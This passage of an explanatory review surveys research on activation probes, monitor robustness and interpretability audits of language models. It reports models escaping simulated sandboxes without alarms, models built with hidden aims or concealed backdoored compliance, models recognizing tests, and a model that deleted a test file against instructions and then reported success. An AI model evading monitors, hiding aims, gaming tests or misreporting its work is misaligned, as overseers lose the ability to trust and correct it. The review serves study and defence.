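Google and Anthropic both use probes to protect widely used products, and both recommend combining the probes with a language model. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind set two thresholds for a probe's score. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the rest. When about 8% of requests went to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. A similar combination cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

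Anthropic's system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe follows every conversation as Claude answers. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from a smaller Claude model reads the exchange, and the system combines the two results:

final z = 0.55 × probe's z + 0.45 × classifier's z

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a classifier on every conversation. Even with so few refusals, at least four out of five would be mistaken if one conversation in 10,000 were harmful.

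Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Nobody found a method that worked for all eight. In an earlier two-stage system without a probe, attackers had found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, they would find about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one is weak evidence that the probe made the system more secure. There is far stronger evidence that the probe made the system much cheaper to run without an obvious loss of security.

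Determined attackers remain a problem for Google's probes too. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, the rolling attention probe missed 42% of them and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 9% of short, direct ones. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

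### When the model changes

Developers update their models often, and an update can change the activations that a probe reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes to detect harmfulness, high stakes, private information and refusal on two open models, altered the models in 12 ways and applied the probes unchanged. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of the tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54%, depending on the method.

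The drop occurred in 57% of the tests of probes for private information but only 8% of those for refusal. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information had usually moved to a different direction rather than disappeared. Duan repaired the old probes without new labels by running the same texts through both versions of a model and fitting a map between the two sets of activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

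A probe can fail seriously after a model update even if its AUROC stays good. If the update adds the same amount to every score, harmful texts still rank above harmless ones, but many harmless texts may now pass the old threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests for this problem in 16 public model updates, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every main comparison. In the base-rate example above, if detection stayed at 95% and the false-alarm rate rose to 15%, about one alarm in 1,600 would be correct.

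False alarms at least doubled in 10 of the 18 main comparisons. In one they fell by half or more, which means that the monitor had become more permissive than its owner intended. The simplest remedy is to keep a set of harmless prompts, run them through the updated model and reset the threshold so that 1% are flagged again. This restored the intended rate wherever Shire and Kim checked it in their first group of updates. The stored prompts need protection, because when the researchers replaced 1% of them with harmful prompts chosen to score high, the new threshold was so high that the monitor caught less than 2% of harmful requests. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones, as Duan did, often preserved the ranking but left the false-alarm rate wrong, so a developer who uses that repair should also check the threshold.

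### Carrying a monitor to another model

A probe for one model normally does not work on another, even if their activations are lists of the same length. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, confirmed this for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, where transferred probes did no better than chance. In October 2026 they reported a method that avoids this problem by using anchors, a fixed set of example texts that every model processes.

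One method joins a text's activations from all layers into one vector and does the same for each anchor. It then measures the angle between the text's vector and each anchor's vector, which is the arccosine of their cosine similarity.

With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, however large the model is. If one model's activations were a rotated copy of another's, the angles would be the same even though the activations themselves differed. A probe trained on the angles in one model can therefore work on the angles in another, to the extent that the two models arrange the texts similarly. The new model has to process the anchors once, but nobody has to label any data for it.

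On average, a transferred probe kept at least 85% of the margin above chance in AUROC of a probe trained on the new model. For unsafe answers to BeaverTails, a collection of risky prompts, the AUROC fell from 94.9% to 86.4%. For Toxic-chat, which consists of real conversations, it fell from 87.5% to 83.6%. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, a probe moved from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion scored 94.8%, close to the 96.0% of a probe trained on the larger model. Developers might therefore be able to do much of the expensive labelling and testing on small models.

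The method was less reliable on model families that were not used to develop it. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred safety probes scored 57.5% on BeaverTails and 66.9% on Toxic-chat. The BeaverTails figure is very uncertain because the newer models gave few unsafe answers. A transferred probe for whether the model would solve a mathematics problem scored 52.4%, barely above chance. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 78.5%, so the information was present, but in a form the transferred probe could not use. Losses were also larger when Bakker and Louizos measured how many cases the probes caught at a 10% false-alarm rate. A transferred monitor is an easy starting point, but checking whether it works on a new model requires some labelled examples from that model.

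### When written reasoning reveals less

Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out before acting, but this reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent, and mentions activations as another possible source of evidence. AISI's researchers found the same trend in tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

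The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved problems that would take a strong competitor in school mathematics about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed test environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and it comes from a pre-release version tested with its safeguards switched off.

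AISI judges in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. The results on probes are consistent with that judgement. Training a model against a probe can teach the model to evade it. A probe also needs labelled examples of what it should detect, whereas someone reading a model's reasoning may notice a plan that nobody thought to label.

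## Auditing a model by examining its internal states

An auditor who can see a model's activations can compare them with those of other models, alter them and investigate unexpected results. The difficulty depends mostly on how much the auditor knows in advance. Looking for a concealed aim is harder than checking that a known safeguard is still in place, because the auditor doesn't know what to measure.

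### Checking that safety training is intact

Anyone can download an open model, remove its safety training and upload the result, sometimes under the original name. Benjamin Sokhansanj counted 8,608 collections of modified models on the sharing site Hugging Face in 2025. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a quick test for such changes, the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS).

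AMS needs the model's weights and 16 contrast pairs for each of three concepts: harmful content, prompt injection, and requests that a model should refuse. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. The scanner takes the difference between the two groups' average last-token activations as its direction. It does this at layers 40–80% of the way through the model and keeps the layer where the two groups lie furthest apart. The measure of distance is

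separation = (m₁ − m₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average projections of the harmful and harmless prompts onto the direction, and s₁ and s₀ are their standard deviations, which measure how widely each group spreads.

Suppose harmful prompts have an average score of 10 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and harmless ones have an average score of 4 with a standard deviation of 1.6. The denominator is 1.41 and the separation is 4.2. If tampering moved the averages to 8 and 6 without changing the standard deviations, the separation would fall to 1.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify about 2% of prompts before the tampering and 24% after it.

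A model passes if its separation is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2. A scan takes 10–40 seconds. Messenger scanned 14 models and also gave each one 20 harmful requests. These eight show the range of results for harmful content:

| Model | Separation | Result | Harmful requests followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B chatbot | 4.66 | Pass | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B chatbot | 5.67 | Pass | 57% |
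| Llama-3.1-8B before chatbot training | 0.69 | Critical | 75% |
| Dolphin 2.9, trained on data without refusals | 1.32 | Critical | 95% |
| Mistral-7B chatbot | 1.39 | Critical | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B chatbot, refusal direction removed | 3.33 | Warning | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9B chatbot, refusal direction removed | 4.54 | Pass | 100% |
| DarkIdol, a Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to be uncensored | 5.45 | Pass | 97% |

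The 57% for the unmodified Llama may be too high, because Messenger identified refusals by searching for stock phrases near the start of each answer.

The thresholds came from these same 14 models. For a fairer test, Messenger left out one model at a time, reset the thresholds using the other 13 and classified the one left out. The results matched the labels for 10 of the 14 models. Two of the four mismatches were reasonable given how the models behaved. Mistral was labelled an ordinary chatbot but followed nearly every harmful request, and the Llama without its refusal direction was classified as critical instead of warning. Judged by behaviour, the scanner was right about 12 models. The two real misses, the altered Gemma and DarkIdol, were among eight models that followed at least 75% of the harmful requests. That is a miss rate of 25%, but with so few models the true rate could be anywhere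 from about 3% to 65%.

The individual measurements are also uncertain. Messenger resampled the 16 pairs to see how much the separation depended on the choice of prompts. The 95% intervals were typically 3.4 wide, and 26 of the 42 (one per model and concept) included the passing threshold of 3.5. The scanner measures separation on the same prompts it used to find the direction, which tends to inflate high values. Messenger therefore recommends reporting the lower end of the interval. Four of the six ordinary chatbots that passed would no longer pass by that standard, so it would produce more false alarms.

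A second check compares the model with a stored record of the original. To pass, the model's direction must have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the recorded one, and the separation must have changed by less than 20%. The Llama without its refusal direction failed, with a similarity of 0.55 and a change of 41%. Messenger also counts the altered Gemma as caught, because the similarity fell as low as 0.70 at some layers. But at the original Gemma's best layer, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by only 15%, so the altered Gemma would have passed a scan of that layer alone.

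Neither check caught DarkIdol. Its separation stayed above 4 at every layer Messenger examined, and he reports that its direction was intact. Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse are partly separate in many models, so fine-tuning could have changed the decision without affecting the recognition. Messenger did not verify this explanation. He recommends also testing the behaviour of any model that passes, which would have exposed DarkIdol after a handful of requests.

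### Comparing a model with a catalogue of known features

AMS covers three concepts chosen beforehand. A sparse autoencoder covers thousands of features, but researchers normally have to train a new one for each model and interpret its features from scratch. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) propose interpreting one catalogue of features and reusing it for every new model.

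They worked with five chatbots of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo. To build a catalogue, they ran the same texts through four of them and trained a shared list of 65,536 features, of which only a few are active at any token. For each model, a separate linear map D turns the active features z back into an approximation of that model's activation. The fifth model then reads the same texts, and the auditor fits only one more map:

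h ≈ Dz

r = h − Dz

Here h is the new model's activation and r is the residual, the part the catalogue doesn't explain. Since z comes from the four reference models, Dz predicts what the new model computes based on what they compute from the same text. The auditor gets a profile of how strongly the new model uses each known feature, and a second, smaller list of features trained on the residual alone.

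Wu and Che built one catalogue without Mistral and another without Qwen. They measured the share of the variation in each model's activations that the catalogue did not explain:

| Model | Unexplained when it helped build the catalogue | Unexplained when it was new |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 35% | 59% |
| Qwen | 53% | 73% |

The catalogue therefore leaves more than half of a new model unexplained. Much of this gap reflects the catalogue's own limits, since it also failed to explain 31–53% of the models used to build it.

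The increase was slightly smaller for Qwen than for Mistral, but the missing part affected Qwen's predictions more. When Wu and Che replaced each model's activations with the catalogue's approximation, the typical probability of the correct next word fell by about 24% in Mistral and 65% in Qwen. An auditor who looked only at the unexplained share would have missed this difference.

To test whether the residual can reveal a hidden aim, they fine-tuned copies of both models to promote an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, defend Ptolemy's astronomy or advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They trained a feature list on the residuals and ranked the features by how much more active they were in answers that showed the planted aim. A feature for the planted aim ranked first in all six runs. In Mistral, the best relevant feature ranked 12th with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th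 with a crosscoder, which learns a shared feature list for two models. Suppressing the six highest-ranked directions while the model wrote cut the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none.

This is a good result for tracing a known behaviour to its internal cause. It is weaker evidence for finding an unknown aim, because the ranking depended on knowing which answers showed that aim. Before the suppression, every test prompt brought out the planted behaviour, so an auditor could have noticed the mousse by reading the answers. The control prompts are also weak evidence against side effects, because the measure was how often the planted aim appeared, and it had never appeared in those answers even before the suppression. Wu and Che note that the suppression can make answers generic.

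In the unmodified Qwen, the residual contained a group of features for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law and order. Suppressing these features lowered the share of political prompts that Qwen refused from 100% to 64%, and the share of its answers on social issues that it framed around law and order from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 unrelated prompts were essentially unchanged. This finding depends on the choice of reference models, none of which were Chinese. If the catalogue had included a model closer to Qwen, it might have contained these features, and they would not have appeared in the residual. The method would also miss a fault in a new model if all the reference models shared it. Wu and Che do not give a false-alarm rate, and an auditor would still have to interpret the features in the residual, which numbered 2,939 for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen.

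### Disturbing the activations to expose a hidden weakness

A model may refuse every harmful request in a test even though a small change to its activations would make it comply. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models with this weakness to test which audits would detect it. They trained small versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen so that each kept refusing in normal use but complied when the researchers added a particular vector to its activations at a middle layer. The vector was only 6% as long as a typical activation at that layer.

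Ordinary tests did not expose the altered models, which followed 0–5% of direct harmful requests, compared with 0–13% for the originals. A probe trained on each original model to distinguish refusals from compliant answers worked almost perfectly on both the original and altered versions. This was a weak check because the probe used activations from finished answers, where refusals and compliant answers already differ in their words. At the last token of the request, the altered models' middle-layer activations were close to those of an openly harmful model. A probe at that point might have exposed the altered models, but the auditor would have needed a harmful version of the model for comparison.

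Disturbing the activations gave a clear result. For each request, a search looked for a small change at the middle layer that would make a compliant answer more likely. The change could be as large as the vector used in training, but the search had no information about that vector's direction. As a control, the researchers made random changes under the same size limit. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model followed:

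| Model | Original, targeted | Original, random | Altered, targeted | Altered, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3% | 1% | 54% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 5% | 86% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 12% | 82% | 7% |

Random changes hardly affected the altered models, which suggests that they were weak in particular directions rather than fragile in general. Steering with a fixed harmful direction gave similar results. At the layer used in training, it made the altered models follow 83–96% of requests and the originals at most 17%. A random direction had no such effect on Gemma or Llama, even at four times the strength, but in Qwen it raised compliance to 92% at some layers at that strength. An auditor who steered that strongly without also testing a random direction could have mistaken general disruption for a specific weakness.

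The altered models also lost their safety training faster. Fine-tuning on harmful examples brought them to 80% compliance within five steps, while the originals took 10 to 25 on average.

In Llama, the altered version was also easier to attack through the prompt. An automated search used the model's weights to find strings that get past refusals. Out of 25 requests, it succeeded on 52% with the altered version and 16% with the original. The researchers do not claim that prompting would get past refusals without access to the weights. The ordinary tests included only 15 jailbreak prompts, of which the altered Llama followed five and the original none. Jiang and colleagues attribute this difference to chance because it was not statistically significant and went the other way in Gemma. A behavioural test with more prompts might have detected the alteration.

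An audit of this kind produces a comparison rather than a pass or fail. The original Qwen complied with nearly half of the requests under a targeted change, and there is no agreed limit on how much compliance is acceptable. The auditor therefore needs a trusted version of the model, or at least a random control, to judge the result. Of four publicly released models with safety training, only Qwen2.5-7B responded significantly more to the harmful direction than to a random one, following 16 of 60 requests compared with 8 under the random direction. So far there is no sign that ordinary training often produces models like the ones built for the study.

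### Searching for an unknown aim

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an aim planted in a model. They trained the model to exploit errors in the system that scores answers during training, a form of reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what to look for. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it.

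The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to get revealing answers from the model, and searches of the training data. Because they had both the weights and the data, we can't tell from the exercise how much each contributed. Searching the data might have been enough by itself, and an outside auditor would rarely have access to it. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

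*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) avoided the last problem by using an AI agent as the auditor. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and hostility to AI regulation. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 56 models in all. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it could make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

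With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals, by having a second model write many varied openings for the first to continue. Tools that read or changed activations did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

- Where the model had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%.
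- Where it had learned from conversations and had the weaker training, they made almost no difference.
- Where it had the stronger training, they lowered success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

Some internal tools did give the agent useful leads. In a model hostile to AI regulation, it found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, because it drew attention to features about regulation and criticism of government. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations in words, raised it to 14. (Two of the tools that relied on prompting reached 15.)

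The agent often failed to use the evidence it had. For example, one model cheated at programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent investigated those instead.

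The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a better one might get more out of the same tools. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, since narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. An aim that developed over all of training could be more spread out. The benchmark is good evidence that internal access does not automatically make an audit better, but it does not show that prompting is always enough. In an earlier exercise that the researchers cite, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

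### Signs that a model recognizes a test

Developers have begun to include such examinations in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to an output. It has become especially important to determine whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. Auditors cannot tell this from the model's answers if it never mentions the test.

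Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a search for cases where the model recognized a test without saying so. The main tool was an activation verbalizer, which turns an activation into a short description in words. Anthropic first removed test scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. It then applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's answers and had a grader look for signs that the model took the situation for a test.

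There were no such signs in 83.0% of the model's turns. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and the remaining 7.6% showed recognition, mostly unspoken. In one scenario, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace and refused to buy enriched uranium. Its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a safety evaluation.

As a control, Anthropic applied the same method to about 2,700 turns of internal use and found signs of recognition in only seven (0.3%), so the verbalizer is unlikely to be mentioning tests regardless of its input. But the control consisted of programming sessions, while the tests involved dramatic situations such as threatened shutdowns and dangerous discoveries. Anthropic concedes that false signs could be more common in real high-stakes situations. A second method, which used a direction computed from prompts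 with and without phrases such as "this is a test", gave noisy results that matched the verbalizer's only weakly.

To find out whether recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed three directions in an earlier version of the model, for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when unobserved. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately. Cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model increased most, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Random control directions, computed from pairs such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller effects or no significant effect. Even with the three directions suppressed, the model behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Some of the model's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on these directions, though probably not most of it.

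Models' recognition of tests seems to be growing. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. This figure counts whole transcripts and uses a different scale, so it cannot be compared with the 7.6% of turns for Mythos Preview.

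The essay's main criticism is that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognition changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. This is a serious gap because, if recognition influences a choice in 43% of test transcripts, a reader needs to know whether the model would have chosen worse without it. The suppression experiment on Mythos Preview, with its random controls, was an attempt to answer that question.

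### What a clean result proves

How reassuring a clean result is depends on how often the audit would have caught the fault. Let π be the chance of a fault before the audit, m the share of faulty models that the audit misses and f its false-alarm rate. Then

chance of a fault after a clean result = πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f))

AMS missed two of eight models that had lost their safety training and, at its standard thresholds, raised no false alarms on the six that had kept it. If those rates hold, and one in ten models from an unreliable source has lost its safety training, passing AMS lowers the chance that a model has lost it from 10% to 2.7%. If the true miss rate is 65%, the top of the range consistent with a sample of eight, the chance falls only to 6.7%. If whoever altered the model used a method like DarkIdol's, which AMS always misses, the chance stays at 10%, and people who expect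 a scan are the most likely to choose such a method.

An audit that finds nothing is even less reassuring about hidden aims. The average success rate on AuditBench's hardest group of models was 22.2%. If an audit with that success rate found nothing, it would lower a 10% chance of a hidden aim only to about 8%, even if it never raised false alarms. AuditBench cannot be used to measure how often false alarms occur, because all its models have a planted behaviour.

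Repeating an audit adds little if it fails for the same reason each time. Scanning more layers did not expose DarkIdol. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally, and none of the internal tools helped the agent discover this.

A second auditing tool is more useful when it relies on a different method from the first. During training, Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify test files, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The activation verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, though the model never wrote about grading. A sparse autoencoder showed features for knowingly breaking rules but none for being graded. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to learn the feature. An audit using only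 the autoencoder would have found no sign that the model was thinking about a grader. However, the verbalizer could be wrong, and Anthropic did not test whether awareness of a grader influenced the deletion.

Developers could make an audit that finds no faults more informative by planting known faults in copies of the model and having auditors look for them without knowing which copies are faulty. This would give a miss rate for that model, at least for the kinds of fault they planted.

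## Inferring a model's map of meaning from its answers alone

The audits described so far need a model's activations, which most outside auditors can't get. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access to the internals of leading models is very limited and depends on what each developer allows. An outside auditor can usually only send the model questions and read its answers.

Psychologists can't observe how a person's ideas are arranged, so they use word tests to infer which ideas lie close together. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave similar tests to eight open language models. Because the models were open, the researchers could compare the map they inferred from the answers with the one in the activations.

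### Comparing two maps of the same words

An activation may have 4,096 numbers, while a record of a model's answers has one number for every possible response, so a researcher can't compare the two entry by entry. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists use to compare brain activity with other kinds of data, compares the similarities between words instead. The researcher computes how similar each pair of words is in the activations, does the same for the answers, and correlates the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets have a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

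Schiekiera and colleagues illustrate the first step with "cat", "dog" and "rat". In forced choice, the model must pick the two words most related to each of these from a list, here "fur", "wuf", "lab" and "mew". It picks "fur" and "mew" for "cat", "fur" and "wuf" for "dog", and "fur" and "lab" for "rat". Counting the picks in list order gives the vectors (1, 0, 0, 1) for "cat" and (1, 1, 0, 0) for "dog". Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine similarity is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. The other two pairs also score 0.5.

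In free association, the model names whatever words it likes. Suppose it gives four for each animal:

- cat: pet, mew, fur, dog
- dog: wuf, pet, fur, cat
- rat: lab, fur, pet, cat

"Cat" and "dog" share two of their four answers, which gives a cosine similarity of 2/4 = 0.5. "Dog" and "rat" share three, which gives 0.75. The last column below adds invented similarities between activations to show the second step:

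| Pair | Forced choice | Free association | Activations (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| cat, rat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| dog, rat | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The correlation between free association and the activations is −0.87, so the free association answers would badly mislead an auditor. Forced choice gives three identical values, so its correlation with the activations is undefined. One short list per word is far too little data.

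### Eight models and 17.5 million trials

The real experiment used 5,000 common English nouns and eight chatbots with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For forced choice, the researchers shuffled the other 4,999 nouns for each cue word and divided them into 313 lists of up to 16. The model picked two words from each list. For free association, the model gave five words per cue in each of 126 runs. Each test therefore produced about 630 answers per cue per model, and the two tests took more than 17.5 million trials across all eight models.

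Some words turn up as answers to almost everything, so Schiekiera et al. replaced each count with a weight:

weight = max(0, log(share of this cue's answers / share of all answers))

If "pet" makes up 5% of the answers to "dog" and 0.1% of all answers, its weight is log 50, or about 3.9. An answer that is no more common for "dog" than for other cues gets a weight of 0.

They also recorded each noun's activation at every layer in four kinds of context: the web sentences and the question about a word's meaning that Tikhomirova and Wulff had used, and two sets of instructions from the word tests. Before computing cosine similarities, they subtracted the average activation over all the nouns, because a component common to every word could make all the words look alike.

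For comparison, they computed similarities from two older systems, FastText and BERT, and from the activations of the other seven chatbots. These are the average correlations with a model's own activations, over all models, layers and contexts:

| Source of the similarities | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Activations of the seven other models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText word vectors | 0.20 |
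| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The forced-choice correlation of 0.43 is impressive for a method that uses only written answers. Schiekiera and colleagues describe it as about 58% of the alignment that the other models achieve, which is 0.74. Squaring the correlations to estimate how much of the variation each source accounts for gives 18% against 55%, or about a third. The forced-choice result also varied widely; it was 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B when the activations came from the forced-choice instructions, but only 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B when they came from web sentences.

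The map is also imprecise at short distances. On average, only one of a word's five nearest neighbours in the forced-choice map was among its five nearest in the activations. That is an overlap of 20%, compared with 18% for free association and 51% for the other models' activations.

### Why forced choice works better

Free association gives almost no information about most pairs of nouns, because most pairs have little to do with each other. A model asked for the first word that comes to mind also keeps repeating itself, and the roughly 630 answers to a cue contained only about 22 different words on average. "Dog" may share no answers with "ceiling" or "tax", in which case both pairs score 0 even if the model's activations place one pair much closer together than the other.

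In forced choice, each noun appears only once among a cue's lists, so a full set of picks contains 626 different words. Even if the model picked at random, two cues would share about 78 of them (626 × 626 / 4,999). Researchers can therefore distinguish a pair of cues that shares 95 picks from a pair that shares 70, although neither pair seems related. The lists also force comparisons that would never come up otherwise, because the model has to pick two words even if a list for "dog" offers only unrelated ones such as "violin", "ceiling" and "tango".

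Forced choice had its largest advantage over free association for abstract nouns. Its correlation with the activations was about 0.3 higher for words about thought and feeling, and 0.10–0.15 higher for plants, animals and food. This is mildly encouraging for safety work, where most of the important concepts are abstract.

### How much the answers add

An auditor could predict much of a closed model's map without asking it anything, because open models arrange common nouns in similar ways. Schiekiera et al. therefore tested how much a model's answers improve this prediction. They fitted a regression on 80% of the nouns and used it to predict the similarities among the rest. FastText, BERT and the other models' activations together explained 56.9% of the variation. Adding the forced-choice answers raised this by 2.2 percentage points on average, and free associations raised it by 0.2.

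An audit should reveal how a model differs from others, so the mean gain of 2.2 points matters more than the correlation of 0.43. The baselines left 43% of the variation unexplained, and forced choice accounted for about a twentieth of that. Some gains were larger, such as 15.9 points for Gemma with activations from web sentences. But the mean gain fell to 0.4 points when the researchers repeated the analysis without subtracting the average activation.

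The answers differ from model to model. A classifier given a noun's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other nouns identified which of the eight models had produced them 99.96% of the time. With free-association data, it was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. An outside auditor might use such a classifier to check whether a company has quietly replaced one model with another. The classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence about the models' internal geometry, because habits unrelated to meaning, such as favouring words near the top of a list, could also make a model recognizable.

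### From common nouns to a finding about safety

Even a perfect map of these nouns would leave most safety questions unanswered. It might show that a model places "nurse" closer to "woman" than to "man", which could be a sign of bias, but it could not show whether the model recognizes a test or has a concealed aim, because those depend on what it computes in a particular situation. The map also would not give the auditor a probe. Similarities determine how the words are arranged relative to one another but not how that arrangement is oriented in the model's activation space, and a monitor or a steering method needs the actual direction.

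Schiekiera and colleagues note that they tested only frequent English nouns and that forced-choice results depend on how the word lists are made. Their evidence is also correlational, so they suggest altering a model's activations and checking whether its choices change as predicted. They believe the method could in principle work on closed models, though repeating the full forced-choice test would take about 1.6 million queries per model. They did not test models trained to conceal an interest. A model trained this way could presumably learn to avoid word choices that reveal the interest, just as the models in AuditBench learned not to confess.

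### Reported risk-taking and actual choices

A simpler approach is to ask the model how it would behave. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether a model's answers about risk and its actual choices depend on the same internal directions. They gave four open models two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take risks. The models also played two games, one with cards to turn over and one with a balloon to pump up that may burst. In both, continuing earns more but may lose everything.

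The researchers computed steering directions from four kinds of material and added each direction at the same strength during the questionnaires and the games. They measured every effect in standard deviations of the effects of random directions, and counted it only if it was at least 3.5 of these from the random average in the intended direction. The table gives the median effects:

| Source of the direction | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaires |
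|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from descriptions and personality profiles changed what the models reported in 31 of 40 tests, but did not change their choices in any of 40. Directions from the models' own choices did nearly the reverse. Only the instructions affected both, and much of their effect on choices seems to have come from cues such as "as many as possible". When the researchers removed directions for quantities, response formats and similar shortcuts, the instructions kept 32% of their effect on choices, while the directions from the models' own choices kept 74%.

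The directions for reports and for choices were nearly orthogonal, which would be weak evidence by itself. For a better test, the researchers removed from each direction whatever it shared with those for the other kind of output. The effects they tested this way kept 92–102% of their original size. When they combined one direction of each kind, with opposite signs, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases. A model can therefore be made to report caution while it takes more risks. This required access to the activations, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces such models.

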